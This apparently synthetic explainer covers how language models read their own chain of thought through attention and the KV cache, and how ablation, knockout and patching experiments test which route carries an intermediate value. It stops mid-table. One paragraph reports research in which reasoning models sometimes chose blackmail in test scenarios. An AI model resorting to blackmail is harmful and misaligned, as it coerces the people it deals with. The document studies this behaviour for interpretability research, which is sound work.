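# How language models read their own chain of thought back through attention to carry intermediate results

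## How a written reasoning step can influence later tokens

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. It often does better on problems with several steps if it writes out the steps before answering. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called the space for these steps a scratchpad. They gave a model with 137 billion parameters a few worked examples and asked it to evaluate polynomials. It got 8.8% right when it answered at once and 20.1% when it wrote down each term first. The reasoning text a model generates before its final answer is now usually called a chain of thought, and the chain of thought from one particular run is a trace. Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, can produce traces of thousands of tokens.

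Nye and colleagues gave several reasons why writing out intermediate steps might help a model. One was that the model can use the text as a kind of memory, storing intermediate results in it and referring back to them later through attention.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained models thousands of arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with varying letters, digits and signs. A shortened version of the solution is "B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". The 5 in "B = 5" is a written value, an intermediate result that appears as a token in the trace. The model may have used this 5 to get the 6, but the network has other ways to reach 6, and some of them bypass the written 5.

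### One pass per token

To generate text, the model processes the sequence so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion. If f maps a sequence to its next token and x is the prompt, then

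f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins a token to the end of a sequence. The trace is whatever f adds before the answer.

Counting each symbol as one token, the prompt in the example fills positions 1 to 15 and the trace begins at position 16. The 5 appears at position 18 in "B = 5" and again at position 24 in "A = 1 + 5". The model predicts the 6 while processing the equals sign at position 27. Explaining how the 5 influences the 6 therefore requires identifying what information reaches position 27 and which positions it comes from.

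Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into scores for the next token.

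Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions within a forward pass. The MLP is a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. It can add 1 and 5 only if that vector already contains both numbers, so if they come from different positions, attention must first bring them together.

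An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. (A value vector is not a written value. The clash of terms is unfortunate, but standard.) At position 27 the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position from 1 to 27, and divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position 27. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values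 of all positions, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

with all weights on later positions set to zero.

Suppose the key at position 24 scores 4 against the query at position 27, and the other 26 keys score 0. Position 24 then gets a weight of about 0.68, leaving about a third of the weight to the other positions. With a score of 8, the weight is 0.99 and the head's output is close to a clean copy of the value vector at position 24. Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, while value vectors determine what information is copied from it, and Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. A head can attend to a position because the letter B is nearby, and copy the digit from that position. A head can also select positions by distance. Many models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and as *KVBoost* (2026)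 explains, the dot product then depends on how far apart two tokens are rather than on where they are in the text. So a head can learn to favour the token three places back, whatever that token is.

### What attention reads

No position can attend to a later one, so the keys and values at each position stay the same regardless of what follows. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) relies on this property to reuse them exactly. During generation, software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a KV cache and runs the network only at the newest position for each new token. This speeds up generation without changing the output, apart from rounding differences. The memory the cache needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Long traces make this a bottleneck, so *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to shrink the cache.

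Attention reads keys and values computed from the tokens, not the text itself. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, distinguishes three stores that discussions of a scratchpad tend to merge: the history of tokens, the working state that the network computes from it (including the cache), and the characters on the screen. No later pass uses the characters. At position 18, attention reads one key and one value vector for each head in each layer. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, with vectors of length 128, so this comes to 262,144 numbers for a single token, whereas identifying the token among the 32,000 in the vocabulary takes just under 15 bits.

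The keys and values cached at a position are its cached hidden state, and how much they contain beyond the token's identity depends on the layer. In the first layer, the residual stream contains only the embedding, so the key at position 18 reflects only the token 5 and its position. If the model encodes position by rotation, the first-layer value vector reflects only the token. From the second layer on, keys and values are computed from a vector to which attention has already added information from positions 1 to 17. In a model that uses rotation, the two 5s in the trace therefore have identical value vectors in the first layer but generally different ones in later layers.

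Researchers who try to reuse cached text in new contexts have measured how much earlier context changes a passage's cache entries. In *Kamera*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) used models that process images and video as well as text, and compared the entries for a passage processed alone with those for the same passage processed after other material. The relative difference was 0.08 in shallow layers and grew to 0.49 in deep ones. In *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) found median relative distances between 0.34 and 0.45 for retrieved text in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A value of zero would mean that the earlier context had not changed the entries. These measurements don't show how much any answer depends on the difference.

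Depth also limits how later positions can use an intermediate result. Layer 21 computes its keys and values from the residual stream that layer 20 outputs. If a 5 is first represented in layer 20 at some position, later positions can read it only in layer 21 or above, which leaves them only the remaining layers to use it. Once the model writes the 5 as a token, it enters at the first layer and every layer can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information has no other way to get from later layers back to earlier ones. They conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. This does not settle the case of 1 + (2 + 3), which is short enough that a model might compute it in a single pass.

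### Routes from the 5 to the 6

In the simplest case, a written value affects the next token without attention. The last token written is the input at the newest position, so its embedding is in the residual stream there from the start. A model that has just written "3 4 5" can get to 6 from the 5 alone. In this respect a written token resembles the state of a recurrent network, a comparison Merrill and Sabharwal make. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which maps the embedding straight to output scores and so can learn only which token tends to follow which. Adding MLPs without attention allows a more complex mapping, but its input is still one token.

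This route is unavailable in the running example. When the model generates the 6, the last written token is an equals sign, whose embedding is the same whatever the value of B, so the model can get the 5 only through attention.

An attention head at position 27 can fetch the 5 from position 24 or position 18. If it retrieves the part of the value vector that comes from the token's embedding, the model is looking up the digit it wrote. To write the 5 at position 24, however, the model had to either fetch the 5 at position 18 or compute 2 + 3 again. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used a shorter trace, "b = 5, a = 6", in which the 5 is four tokens before the 6. Replacing the part of the hidden state that encodes b at the written digit changed the value of a in 81% of the problem pairs tested, so the model depends on something at that position. But Merin changed the hidden state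 and left the token in place, so the model may be using more than the written digit.

Attention to an earlier position can also retrieve information that the token there doesn't show. By position 24, the model has processed "1 + 5", so its middle layers may already compute the sum there, and a head at position 27 may retrieve a 6 from a position where the text shows a 5. Or the head may attend to the equals sign at position 17, where the model computed the 5 before writing it. Kudo and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on hidden states can decode a result a few tokens before it appears in the text. If someone then changed the written 5 to a 7 and let the model continue, the cache at position 17 would stay the same. Some systems rely on this extra information in the cache. *MEMENTO* (2026) hides finished blocks of reasoning from the model and leaves short summaries in their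 place, but it keeps the cache entries that the model computed for each summary while it could still see the block.

A cached hidden state is a function of the text, so running the same model on the same tokens reproduces it. The state depends on every token up to and including its position, not only on the token written there.

Alternatively, the trace may play no part. Heads at position 27 can attend to the 1, the 2 and the 3 in the prompt, an early MLP can compute 2 + 3, and a later one can add the 1. The answer would then be 6 whatever value the trace gave for B. The model could also compute B while it reads the prompt and store the result in the cache at one of the prompt's positions. Both are direct paths, which lead from the prompt to the answer without passing through the trace.

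A model can use the written trace and the prompt at the same time. All attention heads add their output to the same residual stream, so a 5 from the trace and a 5 from the prompt can both push towards the same answer. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) found such parallel routes in Llama-2 7B on logic puzzles about fictional creatures. The model's heads collected answer tokens from the worked examples, the question and the generated reasoning. In a correct run, every route delivers the same result, so experimenters cannot tell from the trace which routes the model used. To find out, they have to disturb one route and leave the others alone.

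### The trace as an external memory

Written reasoning is often described as external memory, or working memory. The name largely fits, because once the model writes a result, it stays available for later computation to look up by its content. The network therefore doesn't have to hold all intermediate results in its activations, as Nye and colleagues noted. They also expected a benefit from tokens being discrete. Picking a token replaces a slightly noisy vector with a clean embedding, which should keep small errors from building up over many steps. The drawback is that the rest of the information in the vector is lost when the model picks a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) contrasts this with Coconut, a method that feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. Because Coconut doesn't reduce the vector to a single word, the vector can in principle represent several candidate next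 steps at once.

An ordinary reasoning trace works differently from a real external memory. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, trained small transformers to emit special read and write commands with an index. A program outside the network carries out each command, and a stored number stays outside the context until the model issues a read command for that slot. In an ordinary trace, which has no commands or slots, every attention head does a lookup at every position and gets back a mixture based on similarity. Earlier entries also can't be overwritten. In the scratchpad that Nye and colleagues used for 29 + 57, the carry appears as "C: 0", then "C: 1", then "C: 0" again, and all three remain in the context, so a head that retrieves the current carry has to pick out the latest one.

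In the phrase "external memory", "external" is the more misleading word. The text is external because a person can print it, edit it or paste it into another model, but attention reads a cache of one model's internal activations. *LightThinker++* (2026), which trains a model to compress its reasoning into a few special tokens, treats the KV cache as working memory and notes that the compressed memory does not carry over to other models. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) called the generated stream a workspace and reserved "external memory" for an outside environment the model could consult.

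The model has no store for its reasoning separate from the problem statement, although the phrase also suggests one. The prompt and trace are in the same cache, and the same attention heads can read both. A lookup for B from position 27 can attend to "B = 5" or to "B = 2 + 3". It can also miss both, since, as Boman remarks, later computation may ignore what the model wrote.

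## How to test which path carries an intermediate value

In the running example, a model can get the 6 by looking up the written 5, by fetching a sum it computed at position 24, or by working from the prompt. Researchers use five main tests to tell these routes apart, but no single test separates all three.

### Five tests on the running example

An experimenter can edit a written value without access to the inside of the network. They change both 5s in the trace to 7s, give the model the altered text and check the next token. The model should now write 8 if it relies on the trace, or still write 6 if it relies on the prompt. Predicting the exact new answer makes this test stricter than checking only whether the answer changes, because a confused model would write 8 only by luck. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random offsets to the numbers in a reasoning step and records whether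 the answer still matches the original one. A changed answer shows that the edit mattered, but the edit may have merely confused the model.

Editing a written digit also changes the hidden state cached with it, so an edit can't separate the two. When the model processes the altered text, it recomputes every key and value from the edited digit at position 18 onwards. Positions before the edit, such as the equals sign at position 17, keep their old state.

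An attention knockout stops one position from reading another without changing the text. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to trace how two GPT models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last position from reading the sentence's subject in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In the running example, the experimenter would block position 27 from reading positions 16 to 26 in every layer. If the model still produces 6, it can get 6 from the prompt.

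Head ablation replaces each selected head's entire output with zeros or with that output's average over many inputs, which also removes anything the head read from elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Activation patching needs two runs. The experimenter first runs the model on a source problem, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 5; A = ?", with the trace "B = 7, A = 1 + 7", and saves the residual stream at position 24 in every layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the original problem and replaces the residual stream at position 24 with the saved one. If the model now writes 8, even though every token in its context comes from the original problem, the answer depends on the state at that position.

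Patching from a different source run can show whether the model reads more than the digit. In "A = 3 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the trace again has a 5 at position 24, but the final answer is 8. If a patch from this run changes the original answer from 6 to 8, the model must have read information from position 24 beyond the digit itself.

Probes are classifiers trained on hidden states, such as those Kudo and colleagues used. A probe doesn't change the network, so it can show that the sum is readable at position 24, but not that any later computation uses it. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the value. Comparing nearly identical problems can reveal this.

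The table shows the expected results if the model uses only one route and reads the trace at position 24.

| Test | Model looks up the written 5 | Model fetches a sum computed at position 24 | Model computes from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change both written 5s to 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Block position 27 from reading the trace | 6 lost | 6 lost | 6 |
| Block position 27 from reading the prompt | 6 | 6 | 6 lost |
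| Ablate the heads that read position 24 | 6 lost | 6 lost | 6 |
| Patch position 24 from a run with a 7 there | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Patch position 24 from a run with the same 5 but a sum of 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Probe position 24 for the sum | either result | sum readable | either result |

### What a knockout does to the attention weights

A knockout acts on the scores that go into the softmax. If sⱼ is the score of position j, its weight is

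pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

Setting s₂₄ to minus infinity makes exp(s₂₄) zero. The numerators for all other positions stay the same, while the denominator loses the share that belonged to position 24. The other weights therefore grow in proportion until they again sum to one:

p′ⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p₂₄).

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give this formula for a whole reasoning step, with the step's total weight in place of p₂₄. If vⱼ is the value vector at position j, the head's output changes from a = Σ pⱼvⱼ to

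a′ = Σ pⱼvⱼ / (1 − p₂₄), summed over every position except 24.

Take the earlier case in which position 24 scores 4 and the other 26 positions score 0. Before the knockout, position 24 has a weight of 0.68 and each of the others about 0.012. Afterwards, each of the others has 0.038, roughly three times as much. The knockout thus takes away one value vector and amplifies all the rest. Rearranging the two expressions for the output gives

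a − a′ = p₂₄ (v₂₄ − a′),

so the head's output changes by the weight of the blocked position times the difference between its value vector and the average of what remains. If the remaining weight falls mostly on the other written 5, at position 18, that difference may be small, and the model can lose a heavily weighted position with little effect.

To estimate with little compute what would happen if a reasoning step were missing from the text, Wei and colleagues zeroed the attention to that step in one layer, recomputed the heads' output there, and passed the result almost directly to the next-token scores. They note that this neglects second-order effects. If the step were missing, every later position would also have been computed without it, so the keys and values there would differ too. Deleting "B = 5" from the text changes the cached hidden state at position 24, whereas blocking position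 27 from reading "B = 5" leaves that state unchanged, including anything it took from "B = 5".

The attention shortcut performed much worse than deleting the text. Wei and colleagues used each method to rank the earlier steps by importance, then deleted the top-ranked steps and measured how much less probable a later step became. On school maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model, rankings based on deletion scored 231 and rankings based on the shortcut scored 107. The other three models showed a similar gap. The effects that the shortcut neglects probably explain only part of the gap. The shortcut also skipped most of the later layers, and measuring the score by deleting text favours rankings based on deletion.

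### Necessity and sufficiency

The tests in the table support two kinds of claim. A component is necessary if removing it breaks the answer. It is sufficient, in the sense used here, if transplanting its value from another run changes the answer accordingly. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate that neither property implies the other.

Suppose the trace and the prompt each supply a 5, and the model needs only one of them to answer 6, as in an OR gate. Blocking either one alone leaves the other available, so the model still answers 6. The answer breaks only when both are blocked at once. Testing each source separately would therefore suggest that the model needs neither, although it uses both.

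The addition needs both the 1 and the 5, like an AND gate, so removing either one breaks the answer. But if the experimenter starts from a run with "3 + 7" and restores only the 5, the model gets 8 instead of 6, so the 5 alone is not sufficient.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same separation for a simplified network. The effect of a patch depends on βδ, where β is a common factor and δ is the difference between a component's contributions in the two runs. The effect of an ablation depends on βα, where α is the component's contribution in the run under test. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough of the difference to change the answer, patching any one of them changes it, but removing one may have no effect. A successful patch identifies one way to control the output,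 and other pathways may work equally well (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026).

A high attention weight doesn't show that a path is necessary or sufficient. The formula for a knockout shows why removing a heavily weighted position may change little, and later layers may ignore even a large change in one head's output. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared weights and knockouts in a model that answers questions about images. When the question followed the image, the answer position gave the image up to 9% of its attention in any one layer, averaged over test cases. Yet blocking the answer position from reading the image in all 36 layers didn't change accuracy. When the question came first, it still received up to 7%, and blocking it made no difference either. They measured weights and knockouts on different sets of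 questions, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to assume that an attention map shows what the answer depends on.

### Routes that stay open

A knockout blocks only the direct read, so the same information may still arrive through positions in between. If the experimenter blocks position 27 from reading the 5s at positions 18 and 24, it can still read the comma at position 25 and the A at position 26. Both come after the 5s, so attention may already have copied the value into their hidden states, where position 27 can read it in a later layer.

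Abhinandan and colleagues use such a relay to explain a surprisingly small drop in accuracy. When the question came after the image, blocking the answer position from reading the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. Blocking the same amount of random text changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the direct read did matter. But the tokens between the question and the answer had still read the question, and the model could use the information they held. A knockout therefore measures what the direct read adds to what arrives by relay. The researchers also tried cutting off the relay tokens, with less clear results.

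In the running example, blocking positions 16 to 26 together closes every relay for the trace. The prompt can't be a relay, because its positions come before the trace and never read it. Blocking the prompt is less conclusive, because the positions in the trace have all read the prompt, and one of them may hold a result that the model computed from it. So if the 6 survives a block on positions 1 to 15, the model may still not have used the written digit.

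Because of relays, the layer at which a patch is applied also matters. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a ten-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers, and patched the original activations back in one position at a time. In the first layer, patches at corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as patches elsewhere. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from patching the final position. A late patch at position 24 could fail for the same reason, because attention would already have copied the 5 to later positions.

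Other heads may also take over when the experimenter removes some. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single heads across several model families and sizes. The compensation was generally incomplete but varied widely between prompts, and on some it exceeded the original effect. Part of the compensation comes from the normalisation before the output scores, which rescales the residual stream. Removing one head's contribution changes the scale and can enlarge the contributions of the others. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components restore about 70% of the lost effect, which usually leaves enough to notice. An ablation with little effect is therefore weaker evidence than one with a large,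 specific effect.

### Damage that is not specific

Removing heads can ruin a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the written value, so a collapse in accuracy is weak evidence of what the removed heads do. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed heads from four small models to compress them. One model, with 336 heads, originally solved about 63% of a set of school maths problems. Removing the 40 heads that seemed to matter least for the reasoning halved its accuracy, and removing 40 heads chosen by the size of their weights instead reduced it to 1.2%.

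The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from similar layers, and compare the effects. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped heads by their apparent role in logic problems and ablated between 8 and 64 of them at a time. In Qwen3 models, this reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads from outside these groups. But a Mistral model performed much worse in both conditions, so the ablation gave no evidence that its selected heads had a special role.

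The control can also show that an ablation was poorly chosen. In a pilot experiment, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) replaced the output of five supposed reasoning heads with an average, and competition maths scores fell from about 60 to about 50. Replacing five heads from a comparison set had almost the same effect. The paper attributes this to the use of an average, because open-ended maths prompts differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that it is hard to find a suitable set of runs to average over.

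It also helps to check how the answers go wrong. In Mishra's experiments, some choices of heads left only 56–64% of outputs in the expected format, compared with more than 97% for a better choice of the same number of heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) zeroed heads they had linked to step-by-step reasoning in a model with half a billion parameters. The model got numbers wrong, but it also confused the worked example with the problem it had to solve. Such a head may be necessary for a correct answer even if it doesn't fetch an intermediate result.

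Patching needs controls as well. Dura and colleagues patched head outputs from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. Patching a whole set of heads moved the output towards the step-by-step answer, while random activations didn't. Activations from a different problem also moved it, though less, so part of the effect can't have come from the numbers in the problem at hand. The answer should therefore move to the source's value, not merely become more confident or more accurate. Even that can mislead if the patch replaces only part of a vector, as in Merin's experiment on the written digit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how such a patch can combine a direction that reflects the input but has no effect with an unrelated direction that affects the output but is normally inactive. The answer then changes through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

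### Edits that change the computation

A trace in which someone has changed a 5 to a 7 may be unlike anything the model would write itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether this matters in scenarios where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that, for instance, expressed doubt or pointed out alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other traces had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled repeatedly until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Deleting a sentence had a related problem, since the models often wrote the same idea again later in the trace.

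These were decisions without a single correct answer, and an arithmetic value may behave differently. In the running example, the equivalent would be to sample the model until it writes "B = 7" by mistake. The trace would be more natural, but two of the routes would be harder to tell apart, because a model that writes 7 may already have represented a 7 at position 17. An artificial edit does not change the state before it.

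Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a master's project at Brown University, argue that an edit can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. They had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers, with traces in a fixed format such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". When they changed the second copy of the intermediate sum in 256 such traces, here from 511 to 611, the model's next sum matched the edit, here 641, in only 21.1% of cases. When they changed just the first copy, it matched in 9.4%.

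When Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the model's answer matched the edit in every case, even though the original problem still called for 541. The model therefore relied on the written value when the two copies agreed, although the earlier figures alone suggest that it mostly ignores what it has written. In many runs the original and the edited result both had substantial probability, so the choice between sources was often a matter of degree.

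Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit had changed where the heads attend. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems without edits and forced them onto the edited runs. The model now produced the result implied by the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from 20 edited problems, the rate was 14.7%, so the rise didn't come simply from freezing attention. Patching also supported the idea that the edit had changed attention. When they inserted the changed value in one of the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, the model mostly followed it, whereas patches in earlier layers mostly failed. They conclude that the early layers register a conflict in the text and that attention then shifts away from the edited number.

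The evidence is fairly strong for this one step of the addition. Most other steps showed the pattern less clearly, and at the step where the model copies the final sum, it followed the edit less often with either kind of frozen attention than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suspect that forcing foreign attention patterns on a model does some general damage. Their results are a reason to change both 5s in the running example, since changing only one creates a contradiction that a normal trace doesn't contain. Even with both changed, the prompt still says that B is 2 + 3. If the model then answers 6, it can reach 6 without the written 5, but it may still have used the 5 in the original run.

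## Lookup circuits: from theoretical constructions to the iteration head

A transformer with 32 layers has 32 rounds of attention to compute the next token, whether the problem takes ten steps or ten thousand. A longer prompt adds positions to process in parallel, but no more rounds. Writing out steps lifts this limit because the model makes another pass for each token it writes. This only helps if each pass combines the right earlier result with the right part of the problem. Theorists first designed circuits for this by hand, and researchers later found a similar one in small trained transformers.

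### What written steps make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps, measured relative to the input length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

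TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. L contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows logarithmically with the input's length, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. A regular language is a pattern that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Recognising a context-sensitive language takes memory proportional to the input's length.

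The rows differ only if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. If they are, a transformer that answers immediately can't always tell whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another. About log n written steps aren't enough either, but about n² are.

To prove the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal simulate the transformer on a machine that stores only the prompt and the tokens written so far and recomputes the keys and values for each new token. A trace of about log n tokens therefore adds very little memory, and the model stays within L.

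### Pointing at the right input

To simulate a finite automaton, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer write the automaton's state after every symbol. Each new state depends on the previous state and the next input symbol. The previous state is the last written token, so it is already in the residual stream at the newest position, and attention only has to fetch the input symbol.

To fetch the third symbol, a head needs a query that scores highest against the third key. Attention computes averages, so it can produce 1/3 but can't count to 3 directly. If a head spreads its weight evenly over three positions, and one has a value of 1 and the others 0, the output is 1/3. The same method gives the kth input position the value 1/k. But a plain dot product between these values would always pick the first symbol, because the product of 1/3 and 1/k is largest for k = 1.

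Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and rescales the result, in this case to length one. The hash of two numbers x and y is

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

Rescaling removes any common factor, so φ(x/i, 1/i) equals φ(x, 1) for every positive i. Two positions can therefore compare their numbers even if attention has divided them by different totals. The dot product of two hashes is

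φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 if q = k and smaller otherwise. For positive numbers, hashing 1/q and 1/k gives the same result. With q = 3, the score is about 0.990 at k = 2, exactly 1 at k = 3 and about 0.997 at k = 4.

The margin is small and shrinks quickly. Around position 100, the correct position leads its neighbour by about five billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic would round away. The proof therefore assumes higher precision for longer inputs and attention that gives all its weight to the highest score, however small the lead. It also applies layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector, which standard transformers don't do. The construction shows what a transformer can represent, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find it.

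### Reading back what the model wrote

Simulating an automaton never requires attention to retrieve an earlier state from the trace. Simulating a Turing machine is harder, because the machine can write a symbol on a tape, move away and return later to read it. Merrill and Sabharwal simulate it with one token per machine step. Each token records the new state, the symbols written and the direction of movement, but not the whole tape.

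Suppose the machine writes an "a", moves one cell to the right, writes a "b" and moves back. It now has to read the "a", which the trace recorded two steps ago. One attention head combines the moves to determine that the machine is back at its starting cell. Another uses the layer-norm hash to find the machine's previous visit to that cell and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.

The machine may have written to the same cell several times, so the head needs a way to find the latest step. The carries in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad pose the same problem, since old entries stay in the context. Merrill and Sabharwal give more recent steps a slightly higher score. The bonus is smaller than the gap between an exact match and a near miss, so it only decides between exact matches. If the machine has never visited the cell, the head retrieves something whose hash doesn't match, and the model treats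 the cell as blank.

This lookup depends on both the written token and the hidden state cached with it. The token records the symbol and a movement but not a position on the tape, so the key that identifies the cell has to come from an earlier layer that combined the movements. An attention head with access to only the embeddings of the written tokens could not find the right entry.

### Recurrent networks that write out their steps

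Attention can search the whole trace because the cache keeps an entry for every position. Recurrent networks, including recent language models such as Mamba and RWKV, read one token at a time and carry forward only a state of limited size, which saves a lot of memory on long texts. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, asked whether a chain of thought can make up for the smaller memory.

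Chain of thought makes recurrent networks more powerful, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, but not as powerful as transformers. The tasks Wen and colleagues studied include naming the token at a given position in the input and finding the token that follows a given token. A recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than the input fails at both once the input is long enough, however long its chain of thought. A transformer of constant size can solve both without a chain of thought.

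In the proof, one person has the input and another has the question. The first runs the network over the input and sends the second only the network's state. The second then feeds in the question and lets the network reason for as long as necessary. If the network always answered correctly, the second person could ask about every position in turn and recover the whole input from that one state, which is impossible if the state has far fewer bits than the input. The chain of thought can't restore the missing information, because the network generates it from only the state and the question, and the question doesn't contain that information.

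The limit also applies to problems that don't look like lookups. Wen and colleagues' example is deciding whether a graph is a tree, where exactly one path connects any two points. They take a string of bits and attach one point per bit to one of two hubs, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Then they add an edge between the points for two neighbouring bits. This edge joins the two halves into a tree if the points belong to different hubs, and closes a loop if they share one. A network that reads this edge last has to store which hub every point belongs to, because the edge could join any neighbouring pair.

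A transformer can solve the problem by walking through the graph and writing down each point it visits. At a dead end, it has to use this trace to find the point it came from and return there. If it has written 1, 5, 2, 5, and point 5 has no unvisited neighbours left, it should go back to 1, because the first 5 in the trace comes right after the 1. In Wen and colleagues' construction, an early layer uses attention to copy each token into the hidden state at the next position. A later head finds the first 5 and retrieves the 1 from the cached hidden state there, again using information that attention added and the token itself doesn't contain.

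Experiments with Mamba models and transformers of 0.5 to 2 million parameters fit the theory. On graphs of 16 to 64 points, neither kind of model could solve the problem without a chain of thought. With one, the accuracy of the recurrent Mamba models fell quickly as the graphs grew. Both kinds were nearly perfect when they could also search the context with explicit queries. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network with a single transformer layer at the end and a chain of thought can solve every problem in P, which closes the gap in principle. Even without that layer, a recurrent network can retrieve well from a short context, because the limit depends on the size of its state.

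### The iteration head

These constructions show that lookup circuits are possible. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, examined whether training produces one. They used tasks that apply the same rule over and over,

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the next input and sₜ is the state after t steps. One of the tasks was parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0 and flips whenever the next bit is a 1, so the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The last state is the answer.

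Each sequence starts with a token that names the task, followed by the inputs, an end-of-input token and the states. If the task token is at position 0, the four inputs are at positions 1 to 4, the end-of-input token is at position 5 and the model writes the states at positions 6 to 9. Cabannes and colleagues first described how a transformer with two layers and one head per layer could do this. To write the third state, the model processes position 7, which holds the second state, a 1:

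1. The first head attends to the end-of-input token and retrieves its position, 5. The model's own position, 7, is already in the residual stream.
2. The first MLP subtracts one from the other to find out which input comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and retrieves the input there, a 1.
4. The second MLP combines this input with the previous state, which is also a 1, and gets 0.

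The model writes 0 and repeats the procedure at position 8. When it computes the first state, the newest token is the end-of-input token, which represents the initial state of 0.

| Newest position | Previous state, from the token there | Which input comes next | Input fetched | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (end-of-input token) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
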